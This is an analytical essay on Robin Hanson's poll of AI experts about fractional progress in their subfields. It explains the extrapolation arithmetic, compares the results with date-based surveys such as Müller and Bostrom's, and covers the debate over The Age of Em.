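# Extrapolating human-level AI from experts' estimates of progress in their subfields

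## Two ways of asking experts when human-level AI will arrive

Human-level AI usually means machines that can do the mental work people do, about as well as people do it. Definitions differ on how much of that work counts and at what cost, and forecasts of its arrival differ much more. Much of the evidence behind the forecasts comes from polls of experts, which go back to at least 1972, and almost everyone who has run one has asked for a date. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, started asking experts instead how far their own branch of AI had come in twenty years, as a share of the whole distance to human ability. Most said 10% or less. At a constant pace, the remaining progress would take centuries, while experts in date surveys from the same years typically expected human-level AI within a few decades.

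### A date or a fraction

A direct date question asks experts in what year human-level AI will exist, or how likely it is to exist by a given year. An example is "By what year is there an even chance that machines can do most human jobs?" The expert's answer, such as 2045, is the forecast and needs no further calculation.

In a fraction question, an expert estimates how much of the distance from a past starting point to human-level ability their subfield has covered. A subfield here is a branch of AI research such as language processing, robotic grasping or constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a list of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable). For example, a researcher who has worked on robotic grasping for twenty years might say that the field has come a tenth of the way to human dexterity in that time. Her answer covers only past progress, so anyone who wants a date must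 extrapolate from it at an assumed rate, and she might well disagree with the implied date that results.

In *AI Progress Estimate*, the blog post that started his poll, Hanson later added that he wanted people to judge each field as researchers had conceived of it twenty years earlier, since anyone looking back can redefine a field to fit whatever went well. Katja Grace, John Salvatier and their collaborators worded the question more carefully in the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* from AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI. They defined three points: A, where the area stood when the respondent started working in it; B, where it stands now; and C, where software would have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". The answer is the distance from A to B as a percentage of the distance from A to C.

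Point C is specific to each subfield. A speech recogniser reaches it by transcribing speech as well as a person does, even if it doesn't understand a word. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) contrasts narrow software of this kind, which already ran trading systems and fraud detection, with general systems that a person could talk to and that would be at least as smart as people. Date surveys are usually about the general kind. The date question in the 2016 survey was about machines that do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Even if every existing subfield reached its own point C, that target would still be some way off, because somebody would have to make the separate systems work together and some human tasks belong to no subfield.

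### The arithmetic

If a subfield has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *n* years, its average speed is *f*/*n* of the distance per year. The part left to cover is 1 − *f*. Dividing what is left by the speed gives

years remaining = *n*(1 − *f*)/*f*

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gets to the same place by another route: divide *n* by *f* to find how long the whole journey takes, then subtract the *n* years already spent. With *n* = 20 the figures come out like this:

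| Share covered in 20 years | Whole journey (years) | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 500 | 480 |
| 5% | 400 | 380 |
| 6% | 333 | 313 |
| 10% | 200 | 180 |
| 20% | 100 | 80 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 |

The middle column often causes confusion. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list of the known polls, calculates that at a rate of 10% in twenty years, reaching human level takes 200 years. This is correct counting from the start of those twenty years, but only 180 years remain from the day the expert answers.

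Implied dates are least reliable when experts give low percentages. An expert who says 4% and one who says 6% would probably think they agree, yet their implied dates are 167 years apart. One percentage point changes the date by roughly 80 years around 5%, but by only about five years around 20%. (The slope of the formula is −*n*/*f*², so the effect of a small error grows with the inverse square of the answer.) Nobody can measure progress towards human ability to within a percentage point, so a date implied by a low answer is useful for little more than its order of magnitude. It can still distinguish centuries from decades, because a respondent would have to move from 5% to 33% to bring the estimate from 380 years down to 40, and that would be a real change of opinion.

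Averaging makes the problem at the low end worse. If one expert answers 2% and another 18%, their mean answer is 10%, which implies 180 years. Converting each answer separately gives 980 and 91 years, with a mean of about 536. Medians avoid this discrepancy as long as all the experts are describing the same number of years, because the middle answer then gives the middle date. AI Impacts reports medians for its implied dates, and these are the better figures to use.

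### Three assumptions behind the formula

To turn a set of fractions into a year for human-level AI, a forecaster has to assume that distance can be measured on one scale, that the rate of progress stays constant, and that some rule combines the subfield dates into one.

The assumption about scale is easy to overlook because the question sounds natural. While drafting their own survey about dates, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) thought it unclear what constitutes "progress" and whether intelligence can be compared along a single dimension. The choice of scale can greatly change the forecast. Suppose the best program's score on a test rose from 10 to 1,000 in twenty years, and people score 100,000. Measured in points, the program has covered about 1% of the distance and would need about 2,000 more years at the same rate. Measured in tenfold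 improvements, it has taken two of four steps and would need 20 more years. Both descriptions are accurate, but the fraction question leaves the choice of scale to respondents, who may not notice they are making it.

The simplest assumption is that progress continues at a constant rate, and AI Impacts calls the resulting extrapolation naive. The implied date is too late if progress keeps speeding up and too early if it keeps slowing down, which is why Hanson and the 2016 team both asked about acceleration. An expert's answer of "no acceleration" depends on the scale she has in mind, since progress that is steady when measured in tenfold steps is exponential when measured in points.

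Extrapolating from subfields also requires a rule for combining them. Suppose three subfields have covered 20%, 10% and 5% of the distance to human-level performance in twenty years. At those rates, they have 80, 180 and 380 years left. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, which here means 180 years. Someone who requires machines that can do everything would use the slowest subfield instead, which gives 380 years. AI Impacts gives two reasons why its rule might fail. A few subfields might reach human level early and be enough for people to call the result general AI, or general AI might need subfields that do not exist yet. The rule is a convention that the respondents never endorsed, since they were estimating progress only in their own subfields.

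### Inside view and outside view

Hanson described his calculation as an outside view, a term from the psychology of forecasting. Forecasters take an inside view when they imagine the particular steps that lead to an outcome, and an outside view when they set those details aside and work from the record of past progress or of similar cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction, and Kahneman describes its origin in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school curriculum on decision making. After about a year he asked each member how long the rest would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had needed seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

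Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, had already wondered whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about and don't check how long similar ones took. The fraction question addresses that worry by asking experts about what they have seen. They know more about this than anyone, and there is less room for wishful thinking about their own projects.

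Still, calling the fraction question an "outside view" is a stretch. Kahneman says the team went wrong partly by extrapolating the pace of the first two chapters to the rest, and he classes this as the inside view. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* illustrates the inside view with a worker who gets 20% of a project done per day and so expects to finish in five days, which is the same arithmetic as the fraction question. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, argues that the term originally meant reference class forecasting, or checking how often or how fast similar cases turned out a certain way, and that people later extended the term and its good reputation to trend extrapolation and much else. This seems right. Kahneman's curriculum expert could consult a set of finished projects, but there are no finished human-level AIs to consult. Hanson's fraction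 question therefore gives an outside view only in the wider sense of relying on past progress, and the evidence in favour of reference classes does not automatically carry over to it.

### What the date surveys found before 2016

Müller and Bostrom ran the largest of the early surveys that asked for probabilities. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they wrote to four groups: attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, the project of building general rather than narrow systems), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They received answers from 170 of the 549 people (31%).

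Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" because they had found that it provoked resistance. They instead coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person. A 2016 survey used the same term but required the machine to do every task, not just most professions. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of such a machine. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

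Other surveyors who asked for the year by which human-level AI is 50% likely got similar answers. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a poll of attendees at a 2009 AGI conference, and *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports one of attendees at a machine intelligence conference in Oxford. AI Impacts also lists interviews by Alexander Kruel, about half of them with people working on AGI.

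| Who answered | Answers | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 (passing the Turing test) | 21 | 2040 |
| Machine intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 | 2050 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–2012 | 37 | 2035 |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 |
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek association | 26 | 2050 |
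| Müller and Bostrom: most-cited authors | 29 | 2050 |

The medians run from 2035 to 2050. People who attend AGI conferences gave 42% of Müller and Bostrom's answers, and their enthusiasm may bias their estimates. The most-cited authors and the Greek researchers, who had no such commitment, gave dates only ten years later than theirs, which suggests that enthusiasm makes estimates about a decade earlier.

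The effect of refusals is harder to assess. Only 10% of the Greek association replied, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. When Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents, three answered. All three gave earlier years for a 50% chance than their group's mean, but three people are too few to draw a conclusion from. The median also does not show the long tail of late estimates. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, excluding the seven respondents who ticked "never".

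Agreement between surveys is also weaker evidence than it might seem. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* suggests that it mostly shows that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. Organisers who asked for a plain prediction, without probabilities, sometimes got later answers. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people voted on the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said more than 50 years, and fifty said never.

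The two kinds of answer were far apart. For the formula to give a date of 2040, an expert speaking in 2012 would have had to say that her subfield had covered 42% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years. For 2050, she would have had to say 34%. Hanson estimated 5 to 10% for the parts of AI he knew best.

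## Hanson's informal poll, 2012 to 2017

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames Research Center. When he presented a paper on probability at the field's main international conference in 1991, a listener asked him, "How can this be AI, since it uses math?" Probability specialists had started their own conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), so that they had somewhere to publish. Hanson returned to UAI in August 2012 to present *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012), which is about markets where people bet on combinations of events. By then researchers used probability throughout the field, and he compared the other talks with AI as it had been 21 years earlier.

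The demo that impressed Hanson most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. The online version of the paper, *Video In Sentences Out* (2014), describes a test on 749 videos. For each video, the program picked the three most likely of 48 kinds of action and wrote a sentence about each action. Human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences as true of the video and 7.9% as describing a salient event in it. About half the videos got at least one true sentence. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive, once you understand just how hard the problem is".

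He guessed overall that AI had come 5 to 10% of the way from its abilities of twenty years earlier to human level, at least in the areas related to probability, which he knew best. He didn't derive the figure from any test score, and doing so would have been hard because the result depends on how the test is scored. Suppose programs in 1992 would have scored zero on the video test and people would score close to 100%. The program had then covered about a quarter of the distance if its sentences had to be true, but only 8% if they had to be about something that matters.

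Hanson had noticed no acceleration over the twenty years. Over thirty years, he thought the field had slowed down, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance. The twenty years before 2012 leave out Pearl's book, so a thirty-year period would give a faster average pace.

A few other people at UAI with twenty years in the field roughly agreed with Hanson on the fraction and the pace. If 5 to 10% was typical of AI, he wrote, there was probably at least a century to go and "maybe a great many centuries". The formula gives 180 to 380 years. He also doubted that a perfect balance of theory and applications, or of general and specific results, could have more than doubled the field's pace. Even at double the pace, the same fractions would leave 90 to 190 years.

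### How Hanson gathered the later answers

Hanson wanted estimates from senior researchers in other parts of AI, so over the next five years he asked people as he met them and added their answers to his post. He asked Melanie Mitchell at the 2012 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology where she was speaking. Murray Shanahan answered at a conference on artificial general intelligence that December. Three more people answered at a US National Science Foundation workshop on social computing in 2013. Aaron Dollar answered at a private event where he had given a talk on robotics. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered after attending a talk by Hanson. Others answered at closed academic meetings, and Hanson doesn't mention an occasion for the last few.

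Hanson approached people who had been in their field for about twenty years and asked them only about that field. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that researchers who have worked on hard problems for that long are "really aware of all the obstacles they have not solved". He considered their answers a more reliable basis for projection than answers to an abstract question about AI in general.

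He also wanted people to judge a field as researchers had conceived of it twenty years earlier. Without that rule, a researcher in 2012 might have named spam filtering as her subfield and reported enormous progress since 1992, when hardly anyone had thought of it as a problem. If the poll included many such fields, it would mostly reflect the areas where AI had succeeded. Researchers also tend to stop thinking about a problem once they have solved it, so without the rule, someone who defines her field as whatever is still unsolved would report too little progress.

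The rule is sensible, but it is unclear how closely respondents followed it. Hanson stated it only after he had posted the first six answers, and he never published a fixed wording of the question. Two of the later answers don't fit the rule well. Margaret Boden, who wrote a 1977 book on AI, gave a figure for no particular subfield. Thore Husfeldt gave one for "human understandable explanation", which probably few people in 1997 would have recognised as a field of AI.

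### The answers

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, with later updates) collects the answers in a table. The version below follows Hanson's wording where the two differ. Its last column applies the formula to each answer, counting from the year the person answered.

| Year | Person | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few UAI attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
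| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years ago | Not given | None |
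| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Peter Norvig | Speech, translation, question answering, search | No percentage | Not given | Not calculable |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
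| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years ago, now beyond it | Not given | None |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

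Norvig gave no figure. Of the other fifteen answers, twelve are 10% or less, including five of exactly 5%. Cardie's 20% is the only higher figure from anyone who thought their subfield was still short of human level.

Some of the entries are less certain than they look in a table. Hall and Dollar both said less than 1%, so their 1,980 years are a minimum, though AI Impacts enters Hall's answer as 1%. Hanson recorded no period for Husfeldt's answer, so the figure of 3,980 years is based on the assumption that Husfeldt meant the usual twenty. Meese studies human vision, so his 5% for "his field" may describe how well scientists understand it rather than how well machines can see.

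### The median of 372 years

In 2020 AI Impacts extrapolated the answers at a constant rate and got a median of 372 years until human-level AI, or the year 2392. The group counted from 2020, so it also subtracted the years since each answer. For a 5% answer given in 2012, such as Mitchell's, the sum is

20/0.05 − 20 − 8 = 400 − 20 − 8 = 372

The same 5% estimate given in 2016 leads to 376 years, because only four years had passed since then. Subtracting the elapsed years assumes that the subfield kept its old pace in the meantime, which nobody had checked with the respondents.

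Readers can reproduce the median from the table by taking the UAI group's answer as 7.5% and the answers below 1% at their upper limits. If Faltings's and Kautz's answers on constraint satisfaction are included as cases where the subfield has already reached human level, the median of the fifteen answers is Mitchell's, at 372 years. Without those two, it is Meese's, at 374. Counting each subfield once, so that the three answers about constraints don't outweigh the one about analogies, gives about 375.

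This agreement makes the figure look more reliable than it is. Each of the three results comes from a person who said 5%, and the results differ only because of the year in which that person answered. If one of the five people who said 5% had said 10%, the median of the fifteen would have dropped to 239 years. If two had, it would have dropped to 176. People who think their field has come a small part of the way may have little reason to choose 5% over 10%, so the poll is too imprecise to distinguish between two centuries and four.

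Bringing the median down to decades would have taken a much larger change. Five more of the fifteen respondents would have had to say 20%, as Cardie did, which would have made the median about 75 years. "Centuries at the observed pace" is therefore a fair summary of these responses, but the added precision of 372 years is unreliable.

### Experts on the same subfield disagreed

The answers on constraint satisfaction differed widely. Faltings said that programs had already passed human ability twenty years before he was asked. Kautz said that they were at human level twenty years before and had since become superhuman. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, answered 10%, which would leave 180 years to go at the same pace, and she thought progress was slowing down.

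The three respondents may have had different tasks in mind. Once someone has written down all the conditions for a timetable, a computer can search through far more possibilities than a person can. But reasoning about constraints also includes working out what the conditions are, which ones people would be willing to bend, and what to do when they conflict, and people may be much better at that. This is only a guess, because Hanson doesn't report what any of the three meant by human ability. If it's right, they could have agreed about what every existing program can do and still given answers that imply very different dates.

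The answers from Faltings and Kautz also don't fit the scale. The fraction question only makes sense if a field starts below human level. If constraint satisfaction was already at human level at the start, as Kautz said, there was no distance to cover, so its progress can't be expressed as a percentage of that distance. AI Impacts records his answer as "more than 100%", which conveys that the subfield had reached human level but can't be used in the formula.

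The gap was smaller for language. Cardie said 20% in 2013 and Kautz said 10% in 2016. At those rates, human-level language would take another 80 years by her estimate and 180 by his. The periods they described overlap by seventeen years, so the difference can't have much to do with when Hanson asked. If anything, Kautz should have given the higher figure, because he had seen three more years of research and thought progress in language had sped up noticeably in the previous five years. More likely, he put human-level language further away than she did, or one of them guessed high or low.

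Norvig's answer suggests why it is hard to give a single percentage for language. He told Hanson that he agreed with both Cardie and Faltings, and AI Impacts notes his agreement beside their entries. But he then assessed the tasks separately. Speech recognition and machine translation, he said, had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, while deeper question answering still had far to go. Computers had far surpassed people at finding a fact or page relevant to a query when measured by recall (how much of the relevant material they find), and did pretty well on precision (how much of what they find is relevant). AI Impacts remarks that this "seems hard to fit into this framework".

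Norvig's answer is probably the most informative in the poll. He described a subfield in which performance on some tasks was beyond human level, performance on others had become useful, and work on others had barely started. To reduce that to one number, an expert must decide how much each task counts, and Hanson's question includes no rule for doing so. She will report that the subfield is close to human level if she gives most weight to search, but that it is still near the beginning if she cares mainly about understanding.

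The two answers about robots contradict each other less. Dollar said less than 1% for grasping and Legault said 5% for robotics in general, and grasping may be one of the slower parts of robotics. Still, a robot with human-level abilities would need human-level hands, and the formula gives more than 1,980 remaining years for Dollar's answer and 380 for Legault's.

### Reports of acceleration

The entry page at AI Impacts still opens with the statement that only one respondent, in the slowest-moving subfield, had observed acceleration. This was true when the group published the page in December 2014, and the respondent was Dollar. Three later respondents also reported acceleration, and AI Impacts added them to the table without changing the summary. In its 2020 analysis, the group counts nine respondents who gave a view on pace, of whom four (44%) said progress was getting faster, three said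 it was steady and two said it was slowing down. The other six gave no view on pace, and Hanson may not have asked them.

All three reports of steady progress date from 2012. From 2014 on, everyone who mentioned pace reported a change, and twice as many reported a speed-up as a slowdown. Three of them also said when the change began. Kelley put it in the two or three years before July 2015, and Kautz and Legault, who answered in 2016, put it in the previous five years. All three answers imply a start between about 2011 and 2013, so the people Hanson asked in 2012 had little chance of noticing the change.

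Acceleration of this kind makes a twenty-year average a poor guide to the current speed. If half of the 10% Kautz reported for language came in the last five years, the subfield was moving at 1% a year by 2016, twice its average. At that speed, the remaining 90% would take 90 years instead of 180. Kautz gave no such split, so these numbers only illustrate how much the estimate might depend on it. Hanson recorded whether people had seen acceleration but not how much, so nobody can correct the implied dates for it.

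The experts still did not generally agree that AI was speeding up. In January 2015, Rossi reported a slowdown in constraint reasoning, and Meese had reported one in his field a few months earlier. The speed-ups were in language, robotics and the analysis of large data sets.

### Who Hanson asked, and how

The poll covers fourteen named people and a few unnamed ones at UAI. Hanson had no sampling frame, the list of everyone who might be asked that pollsters normally start with, so the poll has no response rate and we can't tell which researchers his respondents represent. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described them in 2016 as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". He made similar complaints about almost every other survey of the time, though, and the only exception was Müller and Bostrom's poll of the most-cited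 AI researchers.

With so few people, the mix of subfields depends largely on which events Hanson attended. Three of the fifteen usable answers are about constraints. Nobody answered for machine learning, in which programs learn from data, although some of the UAI attendees may have worked on it. Nobody answered for computer vision either, unless Meese's reply counts. Asking only people with twenty years' experience probably added to the imbalance, because everyone who answered in 2012 had entered the field by about 1992 and newer specialities have few such veterans. This affects the extrapolation because AI Impacts' calculation uses the median subfield, which is only the middle one among those whose experts Hanson happened to meet.

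Hanson also had a stake in the result, because he had published his own estimate of 5 to 10%, and his suspicion that it was typical, before he asked anyone outside UAI. He then asked people himself, in conversation. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, raised the possibility that he "somehow inspires modesty or agreement in his audience", and noted that the answers match his own views. She also suggested that his small sample might have happened to draw on slow subfields or researchers who are hard to impress.

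The answers give some support to her first worry. Of the twelve percentages that Hanson collected after UAI, eight fall within his own range of 5 to 10%. People who have just heard a number tend to give estimates close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Norvig said he agreed with Cardie and Faltings, so he must have known their answers, and others may have read the post. But 5% and 10% are also the round numbers people would use to mean "a little", so the answers would probably have clustered there without any influence from Hanson.

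The best reason to trust Hanson's poll is that he published answers that went against him. Faltings and Kautz told him that their subfield had already passed human level, Cardie gave a figure twice the top of his range, and four people reported acceleration, which he had not seen. If he had steered his respondents or dropped inconvenient answers, the published results would have fit his view better. He may still have introduced a subtler bias through his choice of whom to ask, but the poll is decent evidence that quite a few senior researchers in the older parts of AI believed their fields had made little progress towards human ability.

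Hanson never asked his respondents for a date, so the years in the table are not their forecasts. Mitchell, for instance, might have thought that human-level AI wouldn't need human-level analogies. Extrapolating from one small group's answers gives centuries, while other groups, asked a different question by different people, said decades. The poll therefore can't show that AI researchers contradict themselves by saying "centuries" when they think about their own work and "decades" when they think about AI as a whole. As Grace noted, different people may be willing to answer each kind of question. Somebody had to ask the same researchers both questions to find out whether the wording or the choice of respondents made the difference.

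## The argument over which experts' answers to trust, 2016 to 2019

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a future in which people run copies of human brains on computers. He calls such a copy an em, short for emulation. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Book Review* (2016) that engineers would make an em by scanning somebody's brain at a microscopic level and simulating it neuron by neuron. They could then turn one skilled worker into a whole workforce by duplicating the em or running it a thousand times faster than a person thinks.

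Hanson's scenario depends on ems arriving before the usual kind of human-level AI, which people write or train without copying a brain. If the usual kind came first, employers would probably have little use for ems. Hanson expected ems in roughly a century, but he acknowledged that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years. Their dates would rule out his scenario, but his poll gave him a reason to set them aside.

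He wrote that at the pace researchers had seen over the previous twenty years, half of their subfields would take about two to four centuries to reach human level. He added that a broadly capable AI would probably need most subfields to reach that level, so it would take "even longer than two to four centuries". These figures include the twenty years already past, so 180 to 380 years remained for half of the subfields.

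Alexander reports Hanson's estimate as at least 400 years, but Hanson gave 400 years as the top of his range for half the subfields, not as a minimum. The difference doesn't change the order of events, because even with an estimate of 180 years, ems would arrive about 80 years before human-level AI.

Hanson's estimate of centuries also depends on the economy growing at its usual speed. He assumed that it doubles every fifteen years, so three centuries contain twenty doublings. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an em economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. Ems would therefore bring AI of the usual kind forward from the 2300s, though they would think so fast that those ten months could feel like ten centuries to them.

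Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of futures where his main assumptions held, and in at least 10% of all futures. If it is useless whenever those assumptions fail, these figures suggest he gave the assumptions roughly a one-in-three chance of holding.

### Hanson's case for asking about the past

Hanson's argument starts from the fact that someone with twenty years in a subfield has watched it progress, while nobody has watched AI as a whole reach human level. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that veterans have a better sense of what remains because they have seen many problems and many techniques. People without that experience see one impressive program and assume the rest must be close. In the 1960s, he said, people thought a machine that could play chess could do anything. An experienced researcher who looked at AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading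 Go professional in 2016, could list the simplifications that made Go easier than other problems.

He also had evidence that forecasts made from the inside view tend to be too early. In *AGI Timelines*, the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey (2016) cites a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo as showing that people make large errors when they ignore the outside view, and adds that forecasters are still reluctant to use it. In Kahneman's example, the team writing a curriculum expected to need about two more years and took eight.

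An error of that size would not be enough to reach Hanson's figures. The date surveys before 2016 had medians between 2035 and 2050, which is 23 to 38 years from 2012. Multiplying those spans by four gives 92 to 152 years, or a date between 2104 and 2164. One team's mistake is also a poor basis for a correction factor, especially one that people retell because it was so large. AI researchers who answer a survey are not planning their own project, so they may be less prone to this error, or prone to a different one.

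*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* raises a more general objection to the step from biased plans to extrapolated trends. It argues that the planning fallacy is only a reason to compensate for a known bias, not a reason to think that extending a trend is a reliable way to predict things in general. This seems right. If experts' dates are too early, the true date is later, but the evidence about planning doesn't show how much later.

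Hanson's other complaint was that answers about abstract, distant events change with the wording. In the interview, Asya Bergal of AI Impacts said that his estimate was longer than many researchers' and wondered whether people just say 50 years about almost any technology. Hanson agreed that researchers say 40 or 50 years when asked for a date, but he doubted that answer because they give a different one when the question changes. He recalled a survey in which people put the loss of most jobs about twice as far away as the point when computers could do nearly everything. He reasoned that if computers can do everything more cheaply, employers will use them, so the two answers should be close.

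An older survey somewhat supports the suspicion that "a few decades" is a stock answer. Muehlhauser quotes a summary of a poll of British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973. They were roughly divided between expecting human-level AI in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50. Forty years later, the typical answer was still a few decades. By then the 20-year predictions were clearly wrong, but it was too early to judge the others.

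Hanson explained why wording matters so much using construal-level theory, a psychological theory about how people think of near and distant things. According to the theory, people thinking abstractly trust simple theories and neglect messy details, but they see the difficulties when they think about a particular case. For example, he said people readily expect to be happily married in life, but when asked whether their present relationship will work next week, they think of everything they have to sort out. Similarly, a question about AI in general tends to prompt abstract thinking, while one about twenty years of work on robotic grasping tends to bring specific difficulties to mind.

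Hanson's theory is hard to reconcile with the evidence about planning. It implies that Kahneman's curriculum writers, who were thinking about a particular project with all its details in view, should have noticed the difficulties, yet they were far too optimistic. The best explanation is probably that the writers were imagining how a plan would go, whereas Hanson's respondents were describing what had already happened. If so, the fraction question has an advantage because it is about the past, and a concrete question about the future would not share it.

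We also can't tell from inconsistent answers which one to believe. If people give one date for machines that can do everything and a much later one for the loss of jobs, either date could be the better forecast, or neither. An expert who has worked on hard problems for twenty years may be too pessimistic about them, because she knows every obstacle in her subfield but can't know which ones a new method will remove.

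### Whether the past pace would last

In the same interview, Hanson explained why he expected progress to continue much as before. His reasons depended on what he called lumpiness, meaning how much of the progress comes in a few big jumps. If human-level AI required a single breakthrough with an average wait of two centuries, it would have about a 1 in 200 chance of arriving in any given year, including the next. If it required thousands of small advances instead, it might arrive 10% earlier or later than estimated, but it would almost certainly not arrive next year.

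Hanson thought AI was closer to the second case. He pointed out that the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and that this pattern is about the same in every academic field. He also cited the record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the largest jumps make up only a small part of the total improvement. He saw AlphaGo as a jump, but no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

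The locomotive record is better evidence than the citation counts. Researchers cite a paper for many reasons, so its citation count doesn't measure how much it improved what machines can do. But the smooth locomotive record covers one kind of machine that engineers kept improving, so it is weaker evidence of how suddenly a new kind can replace an old one.

Hanson accepted that his method assumed no change in the field's regime, meaning its kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives. "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant," he told AI Impacts. He saw no sign of such a change. He said interest in AI had boomed before, in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, and that people had pointed to impressive demonstrations every time.

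Hanson's own poll gave him some reason to worry. Three of the later respondents had reported a recent speed-up in their subfields, and they were the kind of experienced people whose judgement he trusted most. He could reply that researchers had also reported speed-ups during earlier booms, but he had no comparable poll from the 1960s or 1990s to check this.

### Two standards of evidence

Alexander liked and recommended the book, but he thought Hanson's case against early AI was "somewhat motivated". He complained that Hanson had passed over published surveys of hundreds of researchers, made with validated techniques, in favour of "meeting experienced AI experts informally". Yet Hanson had apparently not asked a single neuroscientist when brain emulation would be possible, relying instead on a few hopeful articles by futurists who, according to Alexander, were neither neuroscientists nor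 experts in scanning. Alexander called this an isolated demand for rigor, his term for applying a strict standard only to evidence one dislikes.

The part about the surveys is weaker than it sounds. The largest, by Müller and Bostrom, got 170 answers, many of them from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence. Nobody could have validated the technique either, because human-level AI hadn't arrived and forecasts of it couldn't be checked. Still, Müller and Bostrom published their exact questions and response rates. Hanson named most of his respondents and described what he asked them, but his readers couldn't tell how he worded the question each time or how many people declined to answer.

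McCluskey noticed that Alexander had not held others to the same standard. Müller and Bostrom's survey respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concentrated on a much faster transition, disagreeing with the experts he had surveyed without showing why his own approach was less biased. McCluskey could find no complaint from Alexander about that. The comparison makes Alexander look less even-handed, but it doesn't strengthen Hanson's evidence.

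The charge about brain emulation is much stronger, as Hanson's own formula shows. For ems to be a century away at a constant pace, researchers must have covered about 17% of the distance in the previous twenty years. Only one person in his AI poll reported that much progress for a subfield still short of human level. At 5%, the typical answer in the poll, emulation would be 380 years away and would have no head start over AI.

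Nobody knows what neuroscientists would have said, but the state of their field in 2016 makes 17% hard to believe. Alexander notes that researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode, a tiny worm with very few neurons. The leading project, OpenWorm, was "reluctant to make bold claims" about how closely its simulation resembled the animal's behaviour. He also says a $1.3 billion attempt to simulate a small part of a rat's brain was a legendary failure, partly because of politics. It was also unclear how much small molecules, or the brain's supporting glial cells, affect what the brain does.

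In Hanson's defence, emulation depends partly on computing power, which Alexander called one of the easier things to forecast. A trend in hardware may be a better guide than anyone's intuitive estimate of percentage progress. But faster computers don't settle which details of a brain a simulation has to include, and Hanson offered no measured trend for progress on that question.

Alexander added a historical argument, which he called "very Hansonian", that engineers have usually built a technology from scratch before they understood the biology that does the same job. They built cars with combustion engines instead of imitating muscle, and the Wright brothers' first plane did not flap its wings. This argument is closer than Hanson's poll to an outside view in Kahneman's original sense, because it looks at how similar cases turned out. The cases are few, and Alexander picked them himself,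 but they all suggest that AI would come before ems.

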